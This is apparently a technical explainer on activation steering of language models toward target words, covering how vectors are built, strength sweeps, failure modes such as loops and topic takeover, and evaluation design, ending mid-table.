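# Measuring whether activation steering makes a language model use a target word coherently and in an adapted context

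## What it means to steer a model toward a word

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state, and the output shifts toward whatever the vector represents. This can be a mood, a topic, a habit such as refusing harmful requests, or a single word that the experimenter wants to see in the output, called the target word.

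A simple text search can find a target word, but a text can contain the word and still be useless, for instance because the rest of the sentence suits a different word. Whether the rest of the sentence changes along with the word depends on how the added vector acts inside the model, so a rough description of that process comes first.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Capitalisation and a leading space can change how a word is split. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "weddings" with a leading space is one token, while "Weddings" without one splits into "W", "edd" and "ings" (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*).

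Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token and runs the model again on the longer text. It never revises earlier tokens, so it must choose the "an" in "an umbrella" before it has generated "umbrella".

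A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, to make a prediction. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. The residual stream carries information between layers. It holds one vector per token position (1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL). Each layer adds its results to these vectors instead of overwriting them, so anything added early is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. A closer match gives the token a higher score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

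### The steering operation

Steering changes the residual stream at a chosen place:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector at some layer and token position, $v$ is the steering vector, which has the same dimension as $h$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, a number that scales $v$. The later layers receive $h'$ in place of $h$, and the model's weights don't change. At $\alpha = 0$ the model produces its baseline continuation, the text it would write from that prompt without steering. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the target word.

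Turner and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2023 as Activation Addition. They ran a model on two short contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations (the internal vectors) at one layer, subtracted one set from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model continued a third prompt. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector it produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Earlier work had used gradient descent to optimise each steering vector separately, whereas this method needed one run of the model per prompt. The showcase examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, since each is the most compelling of three tries.

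Activation Addition is the ancestor of current practice and no longer its best example. A vector from a single pair of prompts picks up whatever else happens to distinguish those two prompts. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the next step, Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages the difference over many pairs and gives a more robust vector. The general form is a difference of means:

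$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

$P$ is a set of texts that evoke the target, $N$ is a set of texts that do not, and $h(x)$ is the activation the experimenter records for text $x$, either at the last token of a prompt or as an average over the tokens of a response. Averaging over each set reduces the influence of quirks in individual texts but does not remove systematic differences between the sets. If the texts in $P$ are all longer than those in $N$, for example, $v$ will partly represent length.

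When steering toward a word, it is not obvious what should go into $N$. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that refusal has a natural contrast, because the same question can get either a refusal or a compliant answer, but "bank" does not. They use a task based on the game Hangman, in which the model guesses a word from clues, and contrast "money, finance, teller, account" (bank) with "money, finance, bonds, reserve" (treasury). The subtraction should cancel the shared clues and leave what distinguishes a bank from a treasury. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a simpler method, subtracting the mean activation over 152 neutral words from the activation on "Tell me about" plus the target word.

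The way a steering vector is built has a large effect. Wang and colleagues also built a vector from the model's input embeddings, which represent tokens as they enter the first layer, and gave it the same length, layer and strength as the Hangman vector. GPT-4o rated the shift toward the target on a scale from 0 to 2. On prompts that already evoked the target, the Hangman vectors averaged 1.28 over 15 words and the embedding vectors averaged 0.43. Apparently a vector that identifies the token steers much less effectively than one that the model's middle layers have computed.

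### Layer, position and strength

With $v$ in hand, the experimenter still has to decide where to add it and how much of it to add.

The best layer for steering varies with the target. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found that a love vector worked best at layer 6 and a more abstract conspiracy vector at layer 23. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues chose layer 11 for words and layers 13 and 14 for honesty and refusal. In both studies, the layers used for plain words came before those used for abstract behaviours. Layer 11 is about a third of the way through the model, but *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of multimodal models, found that steering worked best between 0.48 and 0.74 of the depth. The same study found that the layer where a small classifier detects a concept most accurately is not reliably the best layer for steering. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the classifier peaked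 at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. The experimenter therefore has to search over layers, using prompts kept out of the final test.

Practice on token positions is less settled. Turner and colleagues added their vector from the first token of the prompt onward, over as many positions as the contrast prompts filled. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add theirs at all positions of the prompt, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) also covers every token position during generation. Turner and colleagues found that steering at later positions has a stronger effect, but that changing the very last one reliably breaks the syntax. *Steering Awareness* nevertheless uses the last prompt position, so the effect needs checking on the model at hand. Steering toward a word at every new token is likely to cause repetition, because the vector keeps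 making the word more likely after it has already appeared. This is less of a problem for a mood, since a text can stay cheerful without repeating itself.

Strength is the setting people quote most often and the hardest to compare. Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.7$ on Llama, while Turner and colleagues used 10 on GPT-2-XL for a vector from "Anger" minus "Calm". These numbers are hard to interpret without the length of $v$, which some experimenters rescale to 1 and others leave as the subtraction produced it. The ratio $\lVert \alpha v \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ is more informative because it measures the size of the push relative to the state being pushed. For the anger vector at strength 10, the ratio was close to ten, and Turner and colleagues roughly estimated that 90% of the resulting state came from the steering vector rather than the prompt, yet the model still wrote sentences.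 The push must be large enough to produce the target word but not so large that it wrecks the text.

### Two routes to the same word

An added vector can bring a word into the output in two quite different ways. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a formula for the logits of a steered model that separates them:

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\, W^{\top}$$

$W$ holds the stored vector for each vocabulary token, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales its input to a standard size. The term $\alpha v$ is the steering vector, which the residual stream carries unchanged to the end. The term $R(\alpha)$ is everything else that reaches the output, including later layers' responses to the altered state.

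The direct route is through the term $\alpha v$. If $v$ resembles the target word's stored vector $u_w$, adding $\alpha v$ raises the word's logit by $\alpha\,(v \cdot u_w)$, ignoring normalisation. For example, with the invented values $v \cdot u_w = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, the logit rises by 6. If $v$ leaves the other tokens' logits unchanged, this multiplies the word's odds by $e^6$, or about 400, and raises a probability of 0.001 to nearly 0.3. The logit rises wherever the vector is added, whether or not the word fits the sentence at that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded as $\alpha$ grows, so the direct term eventually dominates and the prediction approaches one that depends only on $v$, not on the prompt. At $\alpha = 200$, the most likely next tokens under a vector for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

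The indirect route runs through $R(\alpha)$. Later layers take the altered state as input, and attention passes it on to later positions, so the vector can change the words that lead up to the target as well as the target itself. This effect has no simple formula because it depends on the state the vector is added to and on all the computation that follows. The same vector can therefore have different effects in different contexts.

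*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have such a route. It studies features, which are components of a layer's activity that an auxiliary model separates out, each ideally representing a single concept. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3 activates features for "accountant" before writing the noun or its article, and it continues with "an". Switching off these accountant-type features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the test with all other features frozen, leaving only the direct route open. The effects were much weaker, and the boost hurt about as often as it helped. The article therefore depended largely on later features that respond to the planned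 noun.

They call the two halves of this forward planning (an internal representation causes the later word) and backward planning (the same representation causes a context that suits the word). One can occur without the other. When they used planning features to steer the continuation of neutral story openings, the planned word often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. These experiments boosted individual features rather than adding a difference of means, so they show what a model can do when such features are boosted, but not how often an ordinary steering vector has the same effect.

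An invented example illustrates the difference. The target word is "umbrella", and the prompt is "Before she left the house, Nora picked up". Without steering, the model continues, "a slice of toast and ate it on the way to the bus."

| Steered output (invented) | What happened to the sentence |
|---|---|
| "umbrella" | There is no sentence, only the word |
| "a slice of umbrella and ate it on the way to the bus." | The word replaced "toast" and nothing else moved |
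| "an umbrella, because the sky over the harbour had gone dark." | The article, the object and the reason all suit the word |

The target word appears once in every row, so counting it does not distinguish the rows. A purely direct push would tend to produce "slice of umbrella", where the word became more probable at a single position in a sentence that would otherwise have continued with "toast". In the sentence about the dark sky, the change began before the target word, with "an". The text alone cannot prove which route the vector took, since a vector might also raise the probability of "an" directly, but an experimenter can score whether the sentence fits the word.

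### Presence, coherence and adaptation

Hanna and Ameisen scored steered texts on three criteria. Presence means the target word occurs in the output. Coherence means the text is readable and makes sense as a continuation of the prompt. Adaptation means the words around the target differ from those in the baseline continuation in ways that make the target fit.

Each criterion needs different evidence. A program can check for presence using the steered text and a list of accepted word forms. To judge coherence, a human or machine reader needs to see the prompt and the steered text together. To judge adaptation, the reader also needs the baseline continuation for comparison.

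A steered model can use a target word coherently without adapting the rest of the sentence to it. Wang and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The government moved public reserves to the". The unsteered model continued with "treasury for safekeeping", and with the Hangman vector it wrote "bank for safekeeping". The target word is present and the sentence is coherent, but no other word has changed, because "bank" fits the same sentence as "treasury". The experiment aimed to replace a word with a close neighbour, so it does not test whether the model can build a sentence around a word that the sentence did not already have room for. The prompt also stops right before the slot for the word, so only the words after the slot can adapt. They sometimes do, as when the steered model wrote of "guilt over what she had done" where the unsteered model wrote of "shame in front of everyone".

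With the embedding vector, the model continued the prompt about public reserves with "bank of the river, away from the rising flood." The continuation contains the target word, is good English, and follows "bank" with words that suit it, but public reserves are not kept on a riverbank. This text could pass an adaptation check on its own, but a reader who asks whether it follows from the prompt would reject it.

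Across many outputs, the criteria also don't always improve together. Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for particular words while Qwen-3 models of five sizes continued fragments of simple children's stories. Larger models produced the target word more often and adapted the context more often, for example by changing "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". But their texts were no more coherent than the smaller models' texts. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of outputs met all three criteria.

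## How steered text goes wrong as strength rises

When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the model usually writes its baseline continuation or something close to it. As $\alpha$ increases, the target word starts to appear in sentences that still read well. If $\alpha$ increases further, the text deteriorates until it is unusable. The working range lies between these two extremes, and its position and width depend on the model, the vector, the prompt and the word.

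### Measured curves

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, ran such a sweep on models that produce text and images with the same weights. They built vectors for eight contrasts, such as happy versus sad, scaled each to length 1, and added it at several neighbouring layers while the model described a day in the city. For each of 20 prompts per contrast, a language model acting as judge compared the steered and unsteered texts and picked the one that showed more of the target quality, such as happiness. The share of correct picks peaked at about 0.4 of the strength range, where fluency had already dropped to about three quarters of its unsteered level. At higher strengths fluency collapsed, and the share of correct picks fell too, presumably because broken text no longer expresses a mood.

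The figure of 0.4 does not apply to other set-ups, because Zeng and colleagues chose each range of strengths to end just past the point of breakdown. It is also imprecise. For one of their models, UniAR, they tested strengths up to 100 in steps of 20. The measured peak was at 40, but a finer sweep could put it anywhere between 20 and 60. Their judge also gave credit to a text for being slightly happier than the one it was compared with, whereas a target word either occurs or doesn't, so the curve for a word would probably start to rise at a higher strength.

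Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered one model, Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 15 toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits and impersonations of Marie Curie. They used coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As the coefficient rose, the trait score increased, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and were close to zero at the highest coefficients.

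The two studies differ on whether the first increases in steering strength reduce text quality. Zeng and colleagues describe quality as dropping noticeably only after the steering effect has levelled off, though this doesn't quite fit with the quarter of fluency already lost at their peak. Bas and Novak found a loss of quality throughout the range of strengths.

They also compared steering with telling the model in a prompt what to be. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These gaps are large, but the steered figures are averages over all trials, and no steering coefficient is stated for them. If they include answers from strengths high enough to ruin the text, the gaps would be smaller at a well-chosen strength.

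### Why the word rises and what overtakes it

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain much of this with a simplified model. It has one stored vector per context, one output matrix and no layers in between, and it has learned the next-token frequencies in its training data exactly. For each token $z$, they compare how likely $z$ is after the contexts that evoke the target with how likely it is after the others:

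$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\Big(\sum_{i \in P} \log p(z \mid c_i) \; - \; \sum_{i \in N} \log p(z \mid c_i)\Big)$$

$P$ and $N$ are the two sets behind the difference-of-means vector, $q$ is the number of contexts in each, and $c_i$ is one context. In this model, steering at strength $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of every token by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$, and the softmax then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It follows that

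$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha)$$

where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its score is above the average. But steering keeps moving probability toward high-scoring tokens, so the average rises, and sooner or later it passes all scores but the highest. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and fall.

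In this example, the prompt is "Before she left the house, Nora picked up her", the target word is "umbrella", and the vocabulary has three words. The starting probabilities and scores are invented.

| $\alpha$ | "keys" ($M = 0$) | "raincoat" ($M = 2$) | "umbrella" ($M = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
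| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Under greedy decoding, the model still writes "keys" at $\alpha = 1$, so the experimenter sees no effect even though "umbrella" has become eleven times as likely. At $\alpha = 2$ the model writes "raincoat", a near miss that a search for the target word would count as a failure. The target becomes the most likely word only at $\alpha = 3$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove more generally that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The peaks also move with the context, so the same word can need different strengths after different prompts.

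"Umbrella" never falls in this table because no other word scores higher, but in a real vocabulary another token often does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues listed the most likely next tokens at $\alpha = 200$ for twelve concepts. The tokens were related to the concept but weren't always ones anyone would have asked for. For the lying vector they included "truth", "thieves" and "spiritual", and for the humour vector they included "fidget". In some layers and over some strengths, the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated. If a target word isn't the top scorer for its own vector, its probability will peak at some strength, and steering harder than that will make the word rarer.

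The same model also predicts how steering affects cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts real text. Near $\alpha = 0$, cross-entropy increases in proportion to $\alpha^2$, with a coefficient that depends on how much $M(z)$ varies between likely tokens. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the increase. The probability of the target word starts rising in proportion to $\alpha$, so there can be a range of strengths where the word becomes much more likely but the text gets only slightly worse. On a million tokens of web text, the cross-entropy of real models followed the predicted U-shape around zero. It levelled off at large strengths, because by then the prediction hardly depends on the prompt and can't get much worse.

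The simplified model leaves out layers that real transformers have, but the rise and fall of single tokens still appeared in all sizes and types of model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested. One of their results seems to conflict with the inverted U. They sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a judge marked whether the concept was present. The share of positive marks mostly followed an S-curve, rising and then staying high. They added the vector only to the prompt, while Zeng and colleagues also added it to every generated token, which may explain the difference. The scoring may also matter, because incoherent text can still get a positive label if it contains joyful words. A text search for the target word is even more prone to this error. It gives full marks to "umbrella umbrella umbrella", so measured presence can keep rising long after the text has stopped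 being usable.

### What the failures look like

The continuations below are invented. The prompt is "Before she left the house, Nora picked up", and the target word is "umbrella", meaning the thing that keeps off rain.

| Failure | Continuation | Sign | Presence | Coherence | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infelicitous use | "the phone and umbrella her sister to say she was late." | The slot calls for another kind of word | passes | fails | fails |
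| Wrong sense | "a call from the umbrella company that ran her payroll." | The neighbouring words belong to another meaning | passes | passes | fails for the intended sense |
| Topic takeover | "an umbrella. Umbrellas are made of nylon or polyester, and a good umbrella has eight ribs." | Nora is gone, and the text could follow any prompt | passes | fails | passes |
| Bare-word output | "umbrella" | No verb, no sentence | passes | fails | fails |
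| Loop | "an umbrella and an umbrella and an umbrella and an" | The same few words return without end | passes | fails | can pass on the article alone |
| Nonsense | "umbr - the . wet of - rain . -" | No stretch of it parses | often fails | fails | fails |

One would expect infelicitous use where the direct route dominates. It can occur at strengths where the text around the word is still good English, so it doesn't look like a breakdown.

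Steered text can also use the target word in the wrong sense, which is even easier to overlook. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) steered four models toward twelve concepts, and a judge counted a trial as a success if the text referred to the concept and was at least as fluent as the unsteered version. One of the successes they print for "fruit" describes a woman who opened the door and saw "the fruit of her labors". In one for "country", the model walked through a city and then "into the country where the land stretched", although the concept was apparently meant to be nations. Both texts are fluent and the surrounding words suit the target, so they are wrong only if the experimenter intended a different sense, and a judge has no basis for marking them as failures unless the rubric names that sense.

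Topic takeover is the best documented of these failures, although the evidence comes from steering verbs rather than nouns. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered two models toward a verb tense or an aspect (whether an action is completed, ongoing and so on). Asked for a single sentence without steering, Llama-3.1-8B described the sun setting over the ocean. Steered toward the present tense, it wrote "I am a 25-year-old woman" and described her years without meat. The tense is right and the grammar is fine. Two other wordings of the request, steered the same way, also produced 25-year-olds introducing themselves. When different prompts lead to nearly identical content, the topic is probably coming from the steering vector.

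The main metrics used by Klerings and colleagues didn't detect this shift in topic. They counted an output as degenerate if a part-of-speech tagger found no verb in it, or if it repeated word sequences too much or varied them too little. On this task, 94% of Llama's outputs and 96% of Qwen-2.5-7B's had the right tense and weren't degenerate. The 25-year-old example passes all these checks. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose only slightly in most settings. The shift showed up only when they compared steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The score averaged 0.56 for free sentences, against 0.69 when the model had to copy a sentence and 0.77 when it had to change the tense of one. The topic apparently drifts less when the prompt fixes more of the content.

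Steering toward a word should change the content to some extent, as when steering toward "umbrella" introduces weather. In this task, the prompt asks for any sentence at all, so there is no topic to lose. But when a prompt is about Nora, losing that topic is a real failure. Bas and Novak's relevance scores point to the same failure on ordinary questions, where steered models often displayed the target behaviour instead of answering the question.

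The degeneracy test of Klerings and colleagues detects the cruder failures, because a bare noun has no verb and a loop repeats its word sequences. Under greedy decoding, a model outputs a bare word only if the target is the most likely first token and the end-of-text marker is the most likely token right after it.

Loops and nonsense are probably more closely related than they appear. If the vector acts on every position, including each new token, then at very large $\alpha$ the model produces the same next-token probabilities at every step, regardless of the preceding text. Greedy decoding then repeats one token, while sampling draws at random from a fixed list of related words and punctuation marks. In practice, loops start at values of $\alpha$ well below that limit. Once a loop starts, its tokens are easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't rule out looping.

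Repetition can begin mildly. In one of the successes in Nalagatla and colleagues' study, a man takes "his dog, a dog named Bella" for a walk, and the next sentence mentions the dog again. When they extended their intervention to layers nearer the output, the concept appeared more often but the surrounding text became repetitive, so they ended the intervention between 0.62 and 0.88 of the way through the layers, depending on the model. This fits the two routes described earlier, because a push close to the output directly makes the word more likely and leaves few later layers to rearrange the sentence around it.

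### Which tokens receive the vector

The same vector can work, do nothing or ruin the sentence depending on where the experimenter adds it. Klerings and colleagues had Llama copy the sentence "It is snowing." while they steered it toward the past tense. Adding the vector at the generated token just before the verb, or at all the verb tokens in the prompt, gave "It was snowing." Adding it only at the last of those prompt tokens changed nothing, and neither did adding it once the model was already generating the verb. Adding it to the final tokens during generation produced "It was a day", which has the right tense but no longer mentions snow. They tried only three examples per task, so the ranking of positions is tentative.

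Steered text goes wrong partly because of when the vector is added. The tense of "is snowing" depends on "is", so a vector added after "is" comes too late to change the tense. Likewise, a vector added at a noun's own position comes too late to change the article and verb before it.

The number of steered positions should also matter, because attention collects information from earlier positions, and a vector added at all of them affects the next token through each one. A strength that is harmless at one position can therefore be far too high when applied at all of them. Steering during generation adds the vector again at every step, and each damaged token becomes context for the following ones. If the experimenter steers only the prompt, the model's own unsteered tokens make up a growing share of the context, and the text may recover. Strengths also don't transfer between models. With unit-length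 directions, Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen, whose activations are larger. Within each model, the best strength tended to increase with layer depth.

The direction of the vector also affects how steered text goes wrong. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute a reference direction for each prompt, from the model's original state to its state when the prompt demands the concept. A vector averaged over many examples points partly along this direction and partly to the side. In Gemma-2B-IT, they shrank the sideways part in 25 steps and tested a range of steering strengths at each step. With the sideways part intact, both the concept and invalid outputs appeared at lower strengths. Removing it gave the most stable outputs, but the concept appeared only at higher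 strengths.

Their explanation is that the sideways part contains some of the target concept mixed with other concepts. The target concept appears more easily if its share outweighs the rest, but the other concepts weaken or suppress it if they outweigh it. In both cases, a larger sideways part makes the text more likely to drift away from a sensible continuation. Some of the effect may instead come from the vector's length. Removing part of a vector makes it shorter, so the same setting gives a weaker push, and both the concept and the damage would appear only at higher settings.

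### Whether every word has a working range

For a given prompt, the range exists only if the word appears at a lower strength than the one that breaks the text. The mechanism doesn't guarantee that order, and "body" may be a case where it fails. Nalagatla and colleagues tested twelve concepts with four prompts on each of four models. "Body" succeeded in 7 of 16 trials, the lowest count of the twelve, compared with 15 of 16 for "food". They report that the body senses appeared only at a strength that also broke the sentence.

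This evidence is suggestive at best. Nalagatla and colleagues write a pattern of plus and minus signs, taken from the stored vectors of words for the concept, into the attention parts of the middle layers, rather than adding a difference of means to the residual stream. They stop steering once the concept is present. They also used one setting per model for all twelve concepts, so they didn't tune the strength for "body" separately. When steering toward "body" did work, the word fit naturally into the text, as when a tired man decides to "take a shower and wash his body".

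Whether a word has a usable range of strengths also depends on the model. Steering toward "weapon" succeeded on all four prompts in both Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, but on none in Qwen3-32B. Four prompts per model is a very small sample, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance alone. Single words should be harder to steer toward than these categories, since a dog, a cat or a giraffe all counted as "animal", while only one word counts as "umbrella".

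A word can also have a range of working strengths on every prompt without any one strength that works on all of them. Suppose "umbrella" works between strengths 3 and 6 after one prompt and between 7 and 10 after another. Any single $\alpha$ then fails on at least one of them, and averaging over prompts would make the word look unsteerable. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that this problem can arise in practice. They compared pairs of prompts for the same concept and found that pairs with similar reference directions did not tend to have similar strengths at first appearance (a correlation of −0.034). The right strength for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the right strength for another, even when their reference directions are similar.

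The problem may be the vector itself, which is easier to fix. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples performed best at low coefficients, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and collapsed later. If no range of coefficients works for a word, an experimenter can rebuild the vector from more texts and repeat the sweep before giving up on the word.

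## Choosing target words, prompts and comparison conditions

How well a steering vector appears to work depends on the test. Most models will complete "It was pouring, so Nora opened her" with "umbrella" even without steering. No steering strength will produce a sensible sentence about umbrellas if the prompt is "The square root of 49 is". An experimenter therefore has to fix the target words, prompts and comparison conditions before scoring any text, and has to know which results each choice makes easy to get.

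### Target words

Each candidate word needs a baseline rate, which is how often the model writes it without steering. Fifty unsteered continuations of the test prompts give a rough estimate. If the word occurs in none of them, its true rate is probably below 6%. If it occurs in half of them, there is little room for steering to increase the rate.

Rare words have a lower probability before steering. The push that raised one word's probability from 0.001 to nearly 0.3 in an earlier example would raise a rarer word's from 0.00001 to only 0.004. The ratio of steered to unsteered probability would be about the same for both words, though, so whether rare words look hard to steer depends partly on the measure.

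*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tests the opposite idea, that rarer words are easier to steer. It steers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, by changing that routing instead of adding a vector. Religion was the most steerable of nine concepts even though its words had a higher baseline probability than those of most others, which counts against the idea. Steering was also strong for money, weak for law, and unreliable for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time. Nine concepts are too few to settle the question, so a word list should span several frequency bands.

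Models may be easier to steer toward concrete words. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models toward 24 concepts and measured how much each vector raised the log-probability of the target's words relative to a matched control, such as Paris relative to Tokyo. In Qwen3-8B, the effect averaged 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for persons, 14.6 for cities, 8.2 for animals and 7.5 for abstractions. Animals scored close to abstractions, although an eagle is as concrete as a piano, so concreteness can't be the whole explanation. With about five concepts per category, one unusual word can also change an average substantially.

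A word can be unsuitable because it has too many senses. Wang and colleagues accepted a noun only if its dominant sense in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings, had a frequency ratio of at least 0.7. "Bank" passed, but one of their vectors still made the model write about a riverbank. The filter helps, but the experimenter should also write down the intended sense of each word, because the later checks depend on it.

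Nouns are convenient targets because, in English, the choice between "a" and "an" can depend on the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen found that changing planning features affected the article almost only for nouns that take "an". Models write "a" by default, so they can produce "a lantern" without planning the noun, but they must switch articles to produce "an umbrella". Nouns that begin with a vowel sound therefore give a clearer sign of adaptation. Other languages have similar markers. In Spanish, the same interventions had little effect on the choice between "el" and "la". In Chinese, where a counting word must suit its noun, swapping features produced the expected counting word in up to 52.2% of cases, though the test used only ten sentences.

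Some experimenters first screen words for steerability. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a score called linear accessibility, which is high when a concept at some layer is already aligned with the model's output. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted steering effects in Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85, so screening takes little compute. But it probably favours words that the direct route can reach, which may make it a poor way to choose words for a test of adaptation.

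Hanna and Ameisen also selected words, taking for each model the ten with the most features that promote the word before it appears. The word lists could therefore differ between models, and part of the improvement they saw with model size may come from the words. Screening is legitimate as long as the experimenter reports the removed words and doesn't extend the results to them.

### Prompts that leave room for the word

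The prompt must not contain the target word or close relatives, such as "umbrellas" if the target is "umbrella", because a model can copy them. The word should also fit in a sensible continuation of the prompt, but the unsteered model should seldom write it.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) handles forced cases by excluding every pair of concept and prompt that already matches without steering. The reason, given in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024), is that steering has to change the output in cases where the baseline doesn't already show the target. To check that the word can fit the prompt, the experimenter can ask the unsteered model to continue the prompt using it. If even an explicit request produces only strained sentences, the prompt is a poor test of the vector.

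How much the model can adapt the context depends on how much text it generates between the end of the prompt and the place where the target word could go. The prompts below are invented examples with "umbrella" as the target word.

| Prompt | What can adapt before the target | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Before she left the house, Nora picked up her" | Almost nothing if the noun comes next | Only later words can show adaptation |
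| "Before she left the house, Nora" | The verb, the article and any adjectives | The model may choose a verb that takes no object |
| "Nora looked out of the window." | A whole sentence or more | The word may never come, and much of the text differs by chance |

Hanna and Ameisen used story fragments from the TinyStories collection, similar to "Before she left the house, Nora". They chose fragments of 5 to 15 tokens because they reasoned that a model is unlikely to be planning strongly for another word at that point. Before judging adaptation, they dropped every output that matched the baseline up to the target word. This removes outputs that only swap in the target word, but also those that adapt only after it.

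More distance between the steering point and the target word gives the model room to adapt the words in between, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered models at the end of the line before a rhyme or an answer, which changed the words leading up to it. They report this kind of planning in models with one billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen also changed the intermediate words in rhyming couplets, but then tested whether the new words prepared the new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and let the steered model supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after the original wording and the steered wording, so the changes had not adapted the line to the new rhyme.

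Prompt format also affects the results. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward accepting changes to its own programming. It authorised the change when given options A and B, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. A vector meant for stories therefore needs testing on stories, because one that makes the model pick the target word from a list may not make it use the word in a story.

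### AutoLexSteer as a worked design

AutoLexSteer (Wang and colleagues, September 2026) covers every step from choosing words to scoring. Its 15 targets are belief, ambiguity, moral, guilt, luck, bank, teacher, airport, clinic, machine, responsibility, betrayal, blame, negligence and fault, all taken from the 10,000 most frequent words in a web corpus. At least six concern wrongdoing, and "blame" is also one of the words used to build contrasts for "guilt", so the set provides fewer than 15 independent tests.

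Each target word has source words, which are related words that the vector steers away from, such as "treasury" for "bank". Wang and colleagues took candidates from WordNet and had GPT-4o rate whether each belonged to the same field as the target, differed from it in meaning, and could be confused with it in a guessing game. This left 8 to 13 source words per target, and they reserved three to five of these for testing.

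GPT-4o then wrote 500 pairs of Hangman clue lists for each target and source word. Four filters cut these to about 130, removing lists that gave away the answer, failed a second check by GPT-4o or nearly duplicated another list. The most useful filter used a small classifier trained on the model's internal states and dropped pairs whose lists the classifier couldn't tell apart. Without that filter, the average score on prompts that evoke the target fell from 1.28 to 0.84 out of 2.

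The test prompts, which Wang and colleagues call prefixes, come in three types:

- A same-concept prefix evokes the target, as in "She needed a place to deposit her paycheck and update her balance at the".
- A related-concept prefix evokes the source word, as in the line about public reserves that an unsteered model continued with "treasury".
- An unrelated-concept prefix evokes something else, as in "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local".

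GPT-4o wrote 80 candidate prefixes for each type and target. From each set, Wang and colleagues kept 50 that omitted the intended word, ended on a function word and led a model to produce the intended word in at least three of five samples. This left 2,250 prefixes. They set aside 10% for choosing the layer and strength, and used the same layer and strength for all 15 words within each model.

Wang and colleagues describe a search over steering strengths in steps of 0.5, but the strengths they report, 1.7 for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, aren't on that grid. Their sensitivity curves for Llama also peak at layer 9 and strength 2.0, rather than at layer 11 and strength 1.7. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore redo the search.

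On Llama-3.1-8B, the average judge scores out of 2 were:

| Vector | Same-concept | Related-concept | Unrelated-concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
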